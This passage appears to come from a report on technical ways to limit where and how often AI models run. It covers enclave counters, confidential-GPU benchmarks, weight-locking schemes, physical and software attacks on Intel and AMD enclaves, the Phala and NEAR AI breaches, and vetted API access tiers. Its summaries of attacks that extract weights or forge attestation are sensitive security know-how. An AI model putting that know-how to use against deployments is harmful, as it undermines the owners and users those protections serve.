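The counters added between 0.88% and 1.63% to the time to save or read a 16-byte state, and less than 0.01% for a one-megabyte state. A run count would easily fit in 16 bytes. Moving a state of up to 16 KB to another device took about 1.5 seconds, with the service unavailable for less than 0.7 seconds.

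Wilde and colleagues measured these figures on a small development board with a four-core processor, not on a server with accelerators. The monitor's counters also have to survive a restart, which again requires storage that nobody can roll back. Otherwise, someone could roll back the monitor along with everything it protects. *CRISP* uses replay-protected flash memory, which many vehicles have, but the measurements appear to leave out the time for writing to it.

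Time limits have a similar problem. SGX lost its trusted clock in 2020, although Intel's newer TDX enclaves, which protect a whole virtual machine, have a trusted timer. Keyfort provides a clock that the operating system cannot change and that can measure how long a particular enclave has been running, so a customer could not understate their hours. But the clock counts from the last restart, so checking whether it is 31 December also requires a trustworthy source for the date.

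Wilde and colleagues note that commercial enclaves rarely offer monotonic counters. An owner who wants an offline usage limit on an AI server today would therefore probably have to add and trust extra hardware.

### How much does the protection slow a model down?

Three recent studies compared language models running on Nvidia accelerators with and without enclave protection. Enclaves reduced throughput, the amount of text a machine produces per second, by between about 1% and nearly 40%. The table leaves out the badly configured cases.

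| Study | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |

Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, rented confidential and ordinary versions of the same H100 machine from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The confidential version's performance loss shrank as they gave the model longer prompts and more requests at once. Most of the extra work comes from encrypting data on its way to the accelerator and from starting each piece of computation there. This work stays about the same as the computation grows, so it matters less on a busy machine.

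They also ran the model on Intel processors without an accelerator. Processor enclaves reduced throughput by less than 10% when the model fitted on one processor, but SGX was up to 230% slower when the model ran across two. For small workloads, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a processor enclave. Intel supported the study and provided hardware for it.

The higher figures for the H100 come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, in which Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, tested two models on a Google Cloud machine. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the lower, confidential throughput. The table shows the losses as a share of ordinary throughput, which are 15% and 17%.

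Wang and colleagues also found that protection made users wait about 21% to 30% longer when they sent Mistral-7B ten requests a second. In another of their tests, the model completed only about 1.5 requests a second without protection, so at ten a second the requests must have piled up. The average wait for the first token was 280 seconds even without protection, and the increase to 341 seconds with protection mostly reflects a slightly slower server working through a very long queue. When they instead kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the typical time per request rose by 12% to 16% for Mistral-7B and, leaving out one anomalous result, by about 9% for Qwen3.

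The lowest figures are from Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai, a company that sells the technology. They tested Nvidia's newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They have an obvious interest in a low number, but their comparison is the best controlled of the three because they used the same server, disks and accelerators each time and changed only the confidential mode. They also published their unflattering results, a loss of 30% to 40% with standard software and unsuitable settings.

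The explanation offered for this gap is convincing. Each command the processor sends to the accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it must cross an encrypted channel, and generating one token can take hundreds of commands. In a simplified test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode increased the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When all the commands were bundled in advance, the time increased only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. With bundling and some fixes to the serving software, a single B200 lost less than 1%.

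Bundling doesn't help with the traffic between accelerators, which Blackwell also encrypts. This is why MiniMax-M2.7 lost more on eight accelerators than on four, and why training, which involves more of this traffic, lost 10% to 13%.

Some of the disagreement between the two H100 studies may have the same cause as the gap on the B200, but Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went. Their cloud setup, models and workloads also differed from those at ETH Zurich. Measurement errors can also matter. In one early run, Asad and Grunseid measured a 16% loss for a workload whose real loss was 2%, because an earlier test had left the accelerator in a bad state.

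All of these overheads are much smaller than those of homomorphic encryption. But the studies measured only the overhead of keeping the model and data secret, and none had the enclave keep a count that would survive a restart.

They also provide little evidence about the largest models. Asad and Grunseid tested a single server with eight accelerators, while a model as large as Kimi K3 would have to be spread over several servers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for data passing between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 gigabytes per second for ordinary ones. That slower connection could delay inference on a model split across machines much more than the enclaves do.

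## Weights that work only with a key or on one device

Some schemes let anyone copy the model file but change the weights so that the copy gives useless answers without a secret key, a particular chip or a small enclave. They add little computation while the model runs, and less than protecting the whole model inside an enclave. The evidence that they work comes mainly from experiments, and other researchers have already defeated several of them.

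Many locks shuffle the weights. Suppose one step of a model multiplies the values 2 and 5 by the weights 3 and 4 and adds the results, which makes 26. The owner ships the weights as 4 and 3, so anyone who runs the file without the key gets 23. A device with the key first swaps the values to 5 and 2, and gets 26 again. The swap takes almost no computation. Unlike encrypted weights, shuffled weights can stay shuffled while the model runs.

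### A key inside the accelerator

In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed an accelerator that does this reordering with a key stored in the chip. Their main difficulty was that large language models tolerate a lot of damage. They cite research in which removing a quarter of Llama2-13B's layers only slightly reduced its performance, so shuffling a few values at random would do little to stop a thief from using the model.

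A few unusually large values inside a language model matter far more than the rest. LLA finds the neurons that contribute most to these values, spreads those neurons' influence over a larger group, and shuffles the group in sets of 16. Without the spreading, a thief could restore most of the model by finding the correct positions of only a few important neurons.

LLA was tested on four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, which originally scored between 55% and 65% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The right key cancels out LLA's changes, so the model works as before, but every version tested was unusable with a wrong key. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the number of operations, though these tests ran on an ordinary Nvidia card, not the modified accelerator.

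They then attacked their own lock, allowing two hours per attempt and keeping the best result of three. The attacks returned at most 86% of the protected neurons to their original positions when 256 were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were. An older kind of lock, which flips the signs of values instead of shuffling them, did worse, and the attack recovered its entire key for one of the four models.

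Two hours on one card is very little computing time for an attack on a valuable model. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that retraining a model to work with a wrong key can cost more than training it from scratch. But they concede that someone with enough computing power might use distillation to replace the locked part.

Another problem is that fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes the locked weights and weakens most locks, according to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025). Its scheme, ADALOC, uses the key to choose a set of weights, keeps them in an enclave, and limits later updates to them, so the lock still works in each new version.

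### The fingerprint of one device

A lock can also take its key from the hardware. Small manufacturing variations make every chip slightly different, even from others of the same design. A circuit called a physically unclonable function, or PUF, measures these differences to produce a fingerprint of the chip. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) explains that the fingerprint is harder to extract because the chip produces it when needed instead of storing it.

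Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tested what they call hard locks, which encrypt or shuffle the weights using a device's fingerprint. They used ResNet18, a small image classifier, with ten categories of pictures. It scored 95.4% with the right fingerprint and 10% with a wrong one, no better than guessing. Restoring the weights took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time when the model loaded and added none after that. The researchers expect this time to grow in proportion to the number of weights.

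The strength of a hard lock depends on the fingerprint. One fingerprint tested by Clifford and colleagues counts the clock cycles a graphics card takes to do a series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and by their figures a thief could try all of them on ResNet18 in 4 to 33 days of processor time. It also identifies a type of chip rather than a single device. The RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000 gave the same result, so a thief could buy a matching card. A PUF based on the start-up state of a chip's memory can supply more than 256 bits, which is too many to search, but they estimate an error rate of about 5%, which the system has to correct. Another fingerprint, based on rounding errors, changed with the version of the machine-learning software, so a routine update could lock out an honest customer.

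A strong hardware fingerprint doesn't guarantee that the weights tied to it are secure either. Rajendran and colleagues tied the weights of a small digit-recognising network to a 256-bit PUF key. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) presents an attack that applies to any small connected device protected this way, whatever kind of memory it uses.

Clifford and colleagues also tested soft locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. People often shrink a model to run it with less computing power, by deleting or rounding some of its weights, and this usually does little harm. A soft lock is extra training that makes a model vulnerable, so that shrinking it severely damages its performance. A locked ResNet18 scored 76% on a test of sorting pictures into 100 categories, but 1% after a quarter of its weights were deleted.

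Not every soft lock worked. One that was meant to stop people moving a model between two 8-bit number formats cut accuracy by 41 percentage points on the approved hardware, and by only about 6 points more on the other hardware.

Soft locks are also fairly easy to live with or undo:

- Software can imitate the approved hardware. For OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, this roughly halved the speed, so a second accelerator would make up the difference.
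- Retraining restored most of the accuracy of one locked image classifier in about five passes through the training data. With two other settings of the lock, it never got the model back to the accuracy of an unlocked one.
- In some cases a much cheaper change than retraining also recovered a good deal of the accuracy.

Clifford and colleagues' threat model does not cover anyone with physical access to the approved hardware, which is the most important limitation for an owner who wants to restrict a customer's use. Their hard locks restore the weights in the machine's memory at loading, so a hospital that owns the approved machine might be able to copy them. The locks mainly protect against someone who steals the weights file from the hospital.

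*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more extreme option, in which the manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors, so there is no file to copy. But whoever has the chip can run the model for as long as the chip lasts, and updating the model requires making a new chip.

### Most of the model outside the enclave

The accelerators in phones and laptops generally lack enclaves. The main processors may have them, but *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites a slowdown of about 50 times for running a whole language model there instead of on a graphics chip. Designers have therefore split models so that the heavy arithmetic runs outside the enclave, unprotected, and a small but essential part runs inside it.

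Early schemes for splitting a model put a few complete layers in the enclave, so a thief could copy the other layers and train replacements for the missing ones. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights of every layer, and the enclave puts the intermediate values into the right order for the next layer. The enclave also adds random numbers to the values before they leave, so that the same input looks different each time, and subtracts their effect afterwards.

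Li, Xie and colleagues compared the schemes on Llama2-7B, a language model they had trained to solve school maths problems. For each scheme, they gave the thief everything outside the enclave and less than 1% of the training data, then measured how well a retrained copy performed.

| Scheme | What it protects | Share of the work in the enclave | Score of the retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | None | 42.68% |
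| ShadowNet | Every layer, by disguising the weights | 26.9% | 42.12% |
| Serdab | The first layer | 3.0% | 15.92% |
| SOTER | A random fifth of the layers | 21.4% | 12.60% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.0% | 3.15% |
| TransLinkGuard | Every layer, by shuffling the weights | 0.01% | 0.47% |
| Whole model in an enclave | Everything | All | 1.04% |

An authorised user of TransLinkGuard still got the full 42.68%. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the thief's copy was on average 1.01 times as accurate as one made without access to the weights, compared with 1.73 to 2.23 times for the older schemes. When the thief knew how TransLinkGuard worked and attacked its weakest point, the maths score rose only to 5.29%.

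The figures for computing overhead are less complete, because Li, Xie and colleagues counted operations and did not measure running time. An operation count leaves out the delay from passing values between the graphics chip and the enclave at every layer.

### Tests and proofs

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 attack called ArrowMatch targeted schemes that reorder or rescale the weights, including TransLinkGuard and TSQP. ArrowMatch's developers proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) had broken it by August 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) found another weakness in split models, caused by the design rather than a programming mistake.

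Zhou and colleagues used their own attack to show that several schemes, including TransLinkGuard, TSQP, LoRO and ArrowCloak, also share a weakness. Their restored copies were on average 1.45 times as accurate as copies made without the protected weights. The figure was 1.46 with no protection, so disguising the weights gave almost no protection against this attack.

Zhou and colleagues tested only each scheme's method of disguising weights, not the complete systems, on models of up to 1.5 billion weights. All of these models were fine-tuned versions of public models that the thief also had. A model with no public ancestor might be harder to restore, but only because the thief would have no public version to work from, not because the scheme protects it better.

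They also propose a stronger disguise, which reduced the copies' accuracy to that of copies made without the weights. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to the new defence, and say they do not claim it is secure in general. The new defence is in the same position as TransLinkGuard was in 2024.

Li, Xie and colleagues wrote in the original paper that recovering the order of the weights was impossible, because the chance of guessing it for one layer of a Llama model is 1 in 4,096 factorial, a number with about 13,000 digits. Their calculation is correct, but the later attacks worked without guessing the order.

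The proofs for one-time programs cover every efficient attacker, if their assumptions hold. An experiment with five attacks gives evidence about those five, and perhaps about similar ones. *LoREnc* (2026), which encrypts part of a model's weights, explicitly aims for "practical empirical resistance" instead of a formal guarantee. Clifford and colleagues likewise warn that none of their locks provides security on its own.

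Standard encryption under a strong PUF key has much stronger evidence of security than any of the shuffling schemes, because cryptographers have spent decades attacking the cipher. But it protects the weights only until the device decrypts them.

Many locks may have been seriously attacked only by their own designers. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) reviewed 71 works on models that run on users' devices. About half of the defence papers dealt with theft of the model, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, concludes that shortcuts taken for speed when combining enclaves and language models can cause "catastrophic security regressions". Splitting the model is one such shortcut. There is little reason to take that risk where the accelerator has its own enclave, because running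 everything inside it now slows the model only slightly.

### Where and by whom, but not how often

A secure lock can limit where a model runs and who runs it. An owner could tie a diagnostic model to one MRI scanner, or sell accelerators with a key that unlocks all of its models. The lock cannot count runs, because using the key changes neither the key nor the weights. It also does not restrict what an authorised user asks for.

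In a split model, every request has to pass through the enclave, so the enclave can hold a counter. The counter would need protection against rollback, as any enclave counter does, and anyone who restored the weights could bypass it.

In *OML* (short for open-access, monetizable and loyal), Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) propose a model that needs the owner's permission for every input. The owner signs a fingerprint of each input, as in the version of MLCapsule that sells runs one at a time. MLCapsule relied on an enclave, but OML is meant to be a file that anyone can download and inspect. The owner can count the permissions it issues, but a permission doesn't expire after one use, so the user could run the same prompt repeatedly and collect many different answers.

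Users could delete a separate permission check, so the check has to be built into the model's calculations in such a way that removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that indistinguishability obfuscation, the same impractical tool that quantum one-time tokens rely on, would be enough to achieve this for OML. Their other options are enclaves, homomorphic encryption, ordinary software obfuscation (which has no security proof), and combinations of these.

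Like a k-time program, even an ideal version would have to cap the number of answers to prevent copying. They prove that the safe number is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures how complex the model is, ε is the average squared error of the thief's copy, and δ is the chance that the copying fails. A thief who accepts twice the error needs only about a quarter as many answers. The formula contains an unknown constant, so it doesn't give an owner a number to write into a contract.

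The version they built, OML 1.0, makes unreported use detectable but doesn't block it. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret phrases, and companies that host it put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Testers then send the phrases to the host's public service. If a secret response comes back and the host has no matching permission on record, the host loses its deposit. A host that fails to report a fraction α of its queries escapes n tests with probability (1 − α)^n. For example, a host that hides 10% of its queries has about a 99.5% chance of being caught within 50 tests.

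A model of about 7 billion weights could hold around 1,000 of these phrases with almost no loss of accuracy, and at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. The method works only if testers can send the model questions, so it could work when a company sells access to the public, but not when a hospital runs the model on a private network.

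## Enclaves in service: incidents, physical attacks and audits

A run counter or a prompt filter inside an enclave is useless if the holder can get into the enclave. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke the enclaves of current Intel and AMD servers with devices costing less than $1,000. In November 2026, it emerged that intruders at two companies that sell AI inference in enclaves had been able to reach customers' prompts without needing to break a chip.

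### Physical attacks in autumn 2025

Within days of each other, two research teams published attacks that gave access to data the processor was supposed to keep secret. According to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, WireTap, by an American team, defeated Intel's SGX, and Battering RAM, by a Belgian and British team, defeated both SGX and SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting a whole virtual machine. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the attack devices at $50 to $1,000.

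Those attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. A third, published in late October 2025, worked on current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that it cost them less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such an attack at about $170,000. The new attack affected SGX, Intel's newer TDX and the latest version of SEV-SNP.

Chuang and colleagues obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then sign valid-looking attestation statements for machines with no protection. They also ran AI software outside any enclave while passing the attestation check for Nvidia's accelerators.

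An owner's key service could therefore send the key to the weights to a machine that keeps nothing secret.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, but takes only about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). When The Hacker News (2025) covered the attack, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside research.

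### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks lie outside what their products promise. Intel wrote in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. However, AMD has chosen to fix at least one other physical attack that fell outside the promise, and it lists the updates in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

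TEE.fail may not be fixable on existing chips. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors, so they expect similar attacks to keep working for the foreseeable future.

The weakness came from Intel's decision to support more memory. SGX on personal computers supported up to 512 MB of encrypted memory and had stronger protection against tampering. To support up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a simpler form of encryption and gave up some of that protection. A large language model needs the larger memory, so the old design is unsuitable.

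The vendors' consistent position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers buy enclaves because they don't want to trust whoever operates the machine.

### Attacks and hardware changes in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. The parts cost $159, not counting labour and research. The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine once and can do the rest in software.

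DDRop can make the processor accept old data as if it were new, whereas earlier attacks on current servers could only read memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. On TDX, the researchers read another virtual machine's private memory and got their own virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one. An optional, stronger mode of TDX prevents the memory reading but not the false attestation.

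DDRop also weakens the case for usage counters. Keshavarzi and colleagues treated rollback as a danger only after a restart, but the server designs that DDRop targets cannot guarantee that a program reads current data even while it is running. De Meulemeester and colleagues did not test usage counters, but a counter's reliability depends on the processor's assurance that it is reading the latest value.

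Another attack from September 2026 requires only software, not physical access. *Mior* (2026) reports that it could let a malicious cloud operator read and change memory protected by SEV-SNP or forge valid attestation reports. Vendors accept responsibility for some software attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates released or planned for an earlier one. Intel put more of the burden on its customers after researchers showed that a cloud host could infer sensitive data from TDX machines. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends that developers write enclave software so that its memory use doesn't depend on secrets.

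Intel will phase out SGX in favour of TDX after its Diamond Rapids generation of server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. MLCapsule and several of the published counter designs used SGX, so anyone who builds on them will have to adapt them. In November 2026 AMD announced chips designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, as TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reported, but they belong to its Versal AI Edge line, not its server processors.

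### When the attacker owns the machine

De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest three ways an attacker might get physical access to a cloud server: as an insider at the data centre, by tampering with the hardware before delivery, or through a government order. Cloud companies can guard against the first two. They would also lose a lot of business if customers found out the companies had opened the servers themselves.

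A hospital that runs a licensed model on its own server already has physical access, which is the hard part of attacking a cloud server. It also controls the operating system and can take as long as it likes. An attack then depends on whether anyone at the hospital has the skill and wants to do it, and De Meulemeester and colleagues have reduced the skill required by publishing their designs and code.

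*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that people often confuse three things: hardware that isolates a program, proof of which program is running, and proof of who has physical custody of the machine. Attestation proves which program is running. Some blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by adding proof of custody, either checking that a machine is in a known cloud data centre or accepting only listed processors.

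Those checks depend on the owner trusting the custodian, so they can't help much when the custodian is the customer whose use the owner wants to limit. The owner could put the hospital's server on the list, but the hospital would still have physical access to it. Moving the server to a third party's data centre would restore the protection, but the patient records would then have to leave the hospital.

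### Phala: the protected mode was not in force

Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI services and watched for anyone using them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported that attackers had been stealing data from three hosting companies, in one case since mid-July, and that none of the three knew. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to such companies, dropped all three.

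One of them was apparently Phala, which sells only inference in enclaves. Andrew Miller writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also needed to get into a monitoring system outside the enclave. Miller thinks a properly used enclave should have stopped the theft.

The problem was already partly known. In May, Miller's comparison of providers, *Is private inference real yet?*, had noted that every Phala model it covered ran a development version that gave the operator access. The developer Steve Phillips had reported similar problems. In a separate incident around 1 June, described in Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud service to alter other people's protected machines. Phala fixed the bug and reversed the changes.

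OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but sent none after 11 November. Customers were evidently willing to buy enclave protection without checking that it was switched on. A model's owner can be stricter by keeping development versions off its key service's approved list.

### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the enclave

The other company, NEAR AI, had the protection switched on. An attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program NEAR AI used to run models, and could then run code on one inference server.

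NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the attacker then downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also got into 18 AI agents that were not running in enclaves, and could have observed requests, including confidential ones, being processed on the affected server on 8 November. The company found no sign that anyone had accessed stored conversations or uploaded files from its private chat service.

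The enclave protected data from the operator and the host machine, as its makers promise. But it doesn't protect data from a flaw in the software running inside it, as NEAR AI acknowledges. Attestation didn't help either, because the flaw was in the approved program.

NEAR AI serves open models, so that server held no secret weights to steal. If it had, the program the attacker had taken over would have been using them. An owner who put a run limit in the same program would have risked losing both the weights and the limit in one attack.

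Miller points out that enclave providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented if one of the three breached companies is an enclave provider. Three companies are far too few to conclude that enclaves make a service less safe. The breaches more likely show that small companies can make ordinary security mistakes whether or not they use special hardware.

### Who had checked the software

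In 2025 the company zkSecurity audited dstack, an open-source toolkit that both Phala and NEAR AI build on. Miller knows of no other professional audit of the software behind private inference services, and of no provider that offers rewards for reporting flaws in this software. Volunteers and small firms have done most of the checking. They can read the public code and compare it with the attestation evidence.

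Teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, came close to catching the flaw in the service. Starting in July, it reviewed dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software. In August it noted that some of SGLang's controls required no password, and in September that only one piece of NEAR AI's own software separated those controls from outside requests. But it missed the two flaws that turned this weakness into a break-in, and later wrote that its audits had "recorded the open door and missed both". NEAR AI never set the password, so the weakness teemoon had found also went unfixed.

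Venice is a service that resells private inference. In November, a researcher who goes by KTibow reported that an insider at Venice, or anyone who breached its servers, could have read the answers to supposedly end-to-end encrypted requests. In four reviews of the same code since March, one of them by Miller, volunteers had missed this.

Professional reviews can find many problems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Meta's system for summarising WhatsApp messages in enclaves without Meta being able to read them. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity, even though Meta has far more security staff than Phala or NEAR AI.

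Even a professional review covers only what the reviewers agree to examine and can see. Google's review of TDX 1.5 excluded attacks based on memory access patterns, the kind of leak that TDXRay later exploited, or would exploit, on cloud hosts. It also could not cover one component because the source code was unavailable. Nvidia's confidential computing is even harder for outsiders to check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the systems as proprietary and detailed specifications as scarce.

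A model's owner has some advantages over a Phala customer. The owner chooses the program, can pay for an audit before releasing any weights, and can leave out features it doesn't need. It would still depend on the chipmaker for everything below the program.

### Losing prompts and losing weights

NEAR AI could replace its credentials, fix the flaw and reopen. The leak harmed the people whose data it exposed, and such harm could be severe in a hospital, but it was confined to certain users and requests. By contrast, an owner cannot recall leaked weights, so a single extraction defeats the limits on every licensed copy.

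The risk therefore grows with the number of customers. If each site has a probability p of an extraction in a given year, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one among n sites is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an owner installs a model at 500 hospitals and each has a 1 in 500 chance of losing the weights that year. A single hospital might accept that risk for its patients' prompts. But the owner loses control of the model if even one site leaks the weights, and the chance of that within the year is about 63% if the sites fail independently. They are not really independent, because a flaw in shared software could expose all of them.

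Researchers have shown that enclaves can leak model weights. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted the weights.

The argument for using enclaves anyway is that they make attacks harder. An administrator can copy weights from an unprotected server like any other file, but taking them from an enclave requires exploiting a software flaw or physically tampering with the machine. Either is hard to pass off as an accident and gives the model's owner a much clearer breach of contract to pursue.

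Without technical protection, users often have only a promise about how their prompts will be handled, and Dragos found such promises unreliable. One Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, followed the secret links in about two-thirds of the test requests marked as not to be collected or stored.

This argument is convincing for a hospital administrator who is tempted to run a model more often than the licence allows, but much weaker for a rival company or a government. The equipment for a physical attack costs next to nothing compared with developing a leading model, so only the skill required, the fear of being caught or the difficulty of getting access could deter a serious thief, and access is not difficult if the thief is the holder.

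### What the large laboratories are adopting

Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, after both it and Anthropic had published white papers on the subject. Along with WhatsApp's system, this suggests that large companies find the slowdown tolerable and expect customers to value the protection. But OpenAI was still only testing, and neither example shows that the protection works.

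These systems are also meant to solve a different problem, which is how to stop the company that runs the model from reading its customers' prompts. OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, so it doesn't need the enclave to hide the weights from customers or to count their requests. Google's offer of Gemini for customers' own data centres is a closer match, because Google has to keep the model secret on a machine the customer holds.

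## Metered services: counting on the owner's own servers

Most people who use a leading AI model don't have a copy of it. They send requests to servers run by the owner or a cloud partner, where the owner's software counts each request. This takes almost no computation, and customers can't roll back the counter. However, the owner can usually see who sent each request and what it says.

### Requests, tokens and money

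The server can keep several running totals for each account, such as requests in the past minute, tokens in the past week and money spent in the past month. If a new request would push any total over its limit, the server returns an error.

A cap on spending also caps the number of tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a $1,000 budget covers 125 million input tokens or 25 million output tokens. The model's faster mode costs twice as much, so the same budget covers half as many. Because the length of an answer isn't known in advance, a server enforcing a strict cap has to set aside the cost of the longest permitted answer and then return what is left.

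Owners can set a separate limit for each model. After export controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic brought it back on 1 July 2026. For the first week, subscribers on several plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they needed usage credits. Anthropic had also restored a related model, Mythos 5, but only to a set of government-approved US organisations.

### Proof of identity and purpose

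OpenAI and Anthropic reserve some of their strongest cybersecurity capabilities for customers they have checked. OpenAI calls its scheme Daybreak. The first level, Daybreak Blue, makes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse fewer security requests. Daybreak Red extends this to GPT-6 Astra and adds a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval, and requests to it must come from approved network addresses.

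An individual who wants access must be at least 18 and needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The key contains a login secret that nobody can copy to another device. It protects an account, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues wanted an uncopyable device to protect a program.

OpenAI lets approved customers use the access only on systems they own or have permission to test, and forbids them to resell it or build it into products for other people. Software can enforce only some of these rules, because a company's network looks much the same to the model whether or not the user has permission to test it. OpenAI therefore relies partly on the customer's word, though its filters can block, slow or redirect requests even from approved users.

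The identity check can also go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process, and asked those users to apply again.

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 is for general use. Anthropic said at their launch that Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of users. For the November 2026 versions, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2 as generally available and Mythos 5.2 as open only to approved partners.

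Anthropic says its Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access. Independent researchers can get only the Defense level. Anthropic asks applicants for details of themselves and their organisation, a description of their security work, and a statement that they have the required security controls. For biology, the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 can redirect requests to another model, Opus 5, and that vetted researchers can seek looser safeguards through an invitation-only scheme.

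Anthropic intends some of these restrictions to be temporary. In April 2026 it first gave its strongest cyber model to a small group of organisations, so that they could fix vulnerabilities before similar models became widely available or reached attackers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how it has since widened access. An access list can give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities even if other companies develop similar models within months.

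### The privacy cost

An owner that has checked a customer's identity can link every request to a person or company, and may also keep the text of those requests. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these can include prompts and answers. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days on the models it considers riskiest, with some exceptions for businesses.

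Even an ordinary account with an email address and a credit card lets the provider build a profile of the user. Someone in an online discussion gave the example of a user who asks an AI model about a local restaurant and later asks how to overthrow the Iranian government. The provider can link the two questions and use the first to help locate the user.

To enforce a limit, though, the owner only needs to know that someone has paid for the request and hasn't already used that payment. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to prove this without revealing who paid.

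### Ten credits that nobody can trace

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains the simplest version, Privacy Pass, which websites already use to limit requests from people they don't identify. The user's software picks a random serial number and disguises it, and an issuer signs the disguised number. This is called a blind signature. It works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature appears on a sheet the signer never sees. The software then removes the disguise and has a signed pass that works once. (The standard calls these passes tokens, but they have nothing to do with tokens of text.)

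Ten requests need ten passes, and each pass is worth the same amount. Language models need something more flexible. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, describe a single credential that contains a balance and gives change. If Alice buys ten credits, it works like this:

1. Alice's software picks a random serial number, disguises it and sends it to the server.
2. The server signs the disguised number together with the value 10. It knows that Alice bought ten credits, but it has never seen the serial number.
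3. Alice asks a question that could cost up to 5 credits. She reveals the serial number and proves that it belongs to a signed credential worth at least 5, without showing the signature or her balance. She also sends a disguised serial number for her next credential.
4. The server checks the proof and finds that the serial number isn't on its list of used ones. It adds the number to the list and answers the question.
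5. The answer costs only 3 credits, so the server returns 2. It signs the new credential, which is now worth 10 − 5 + 2 = 7 credits, without learning that total.

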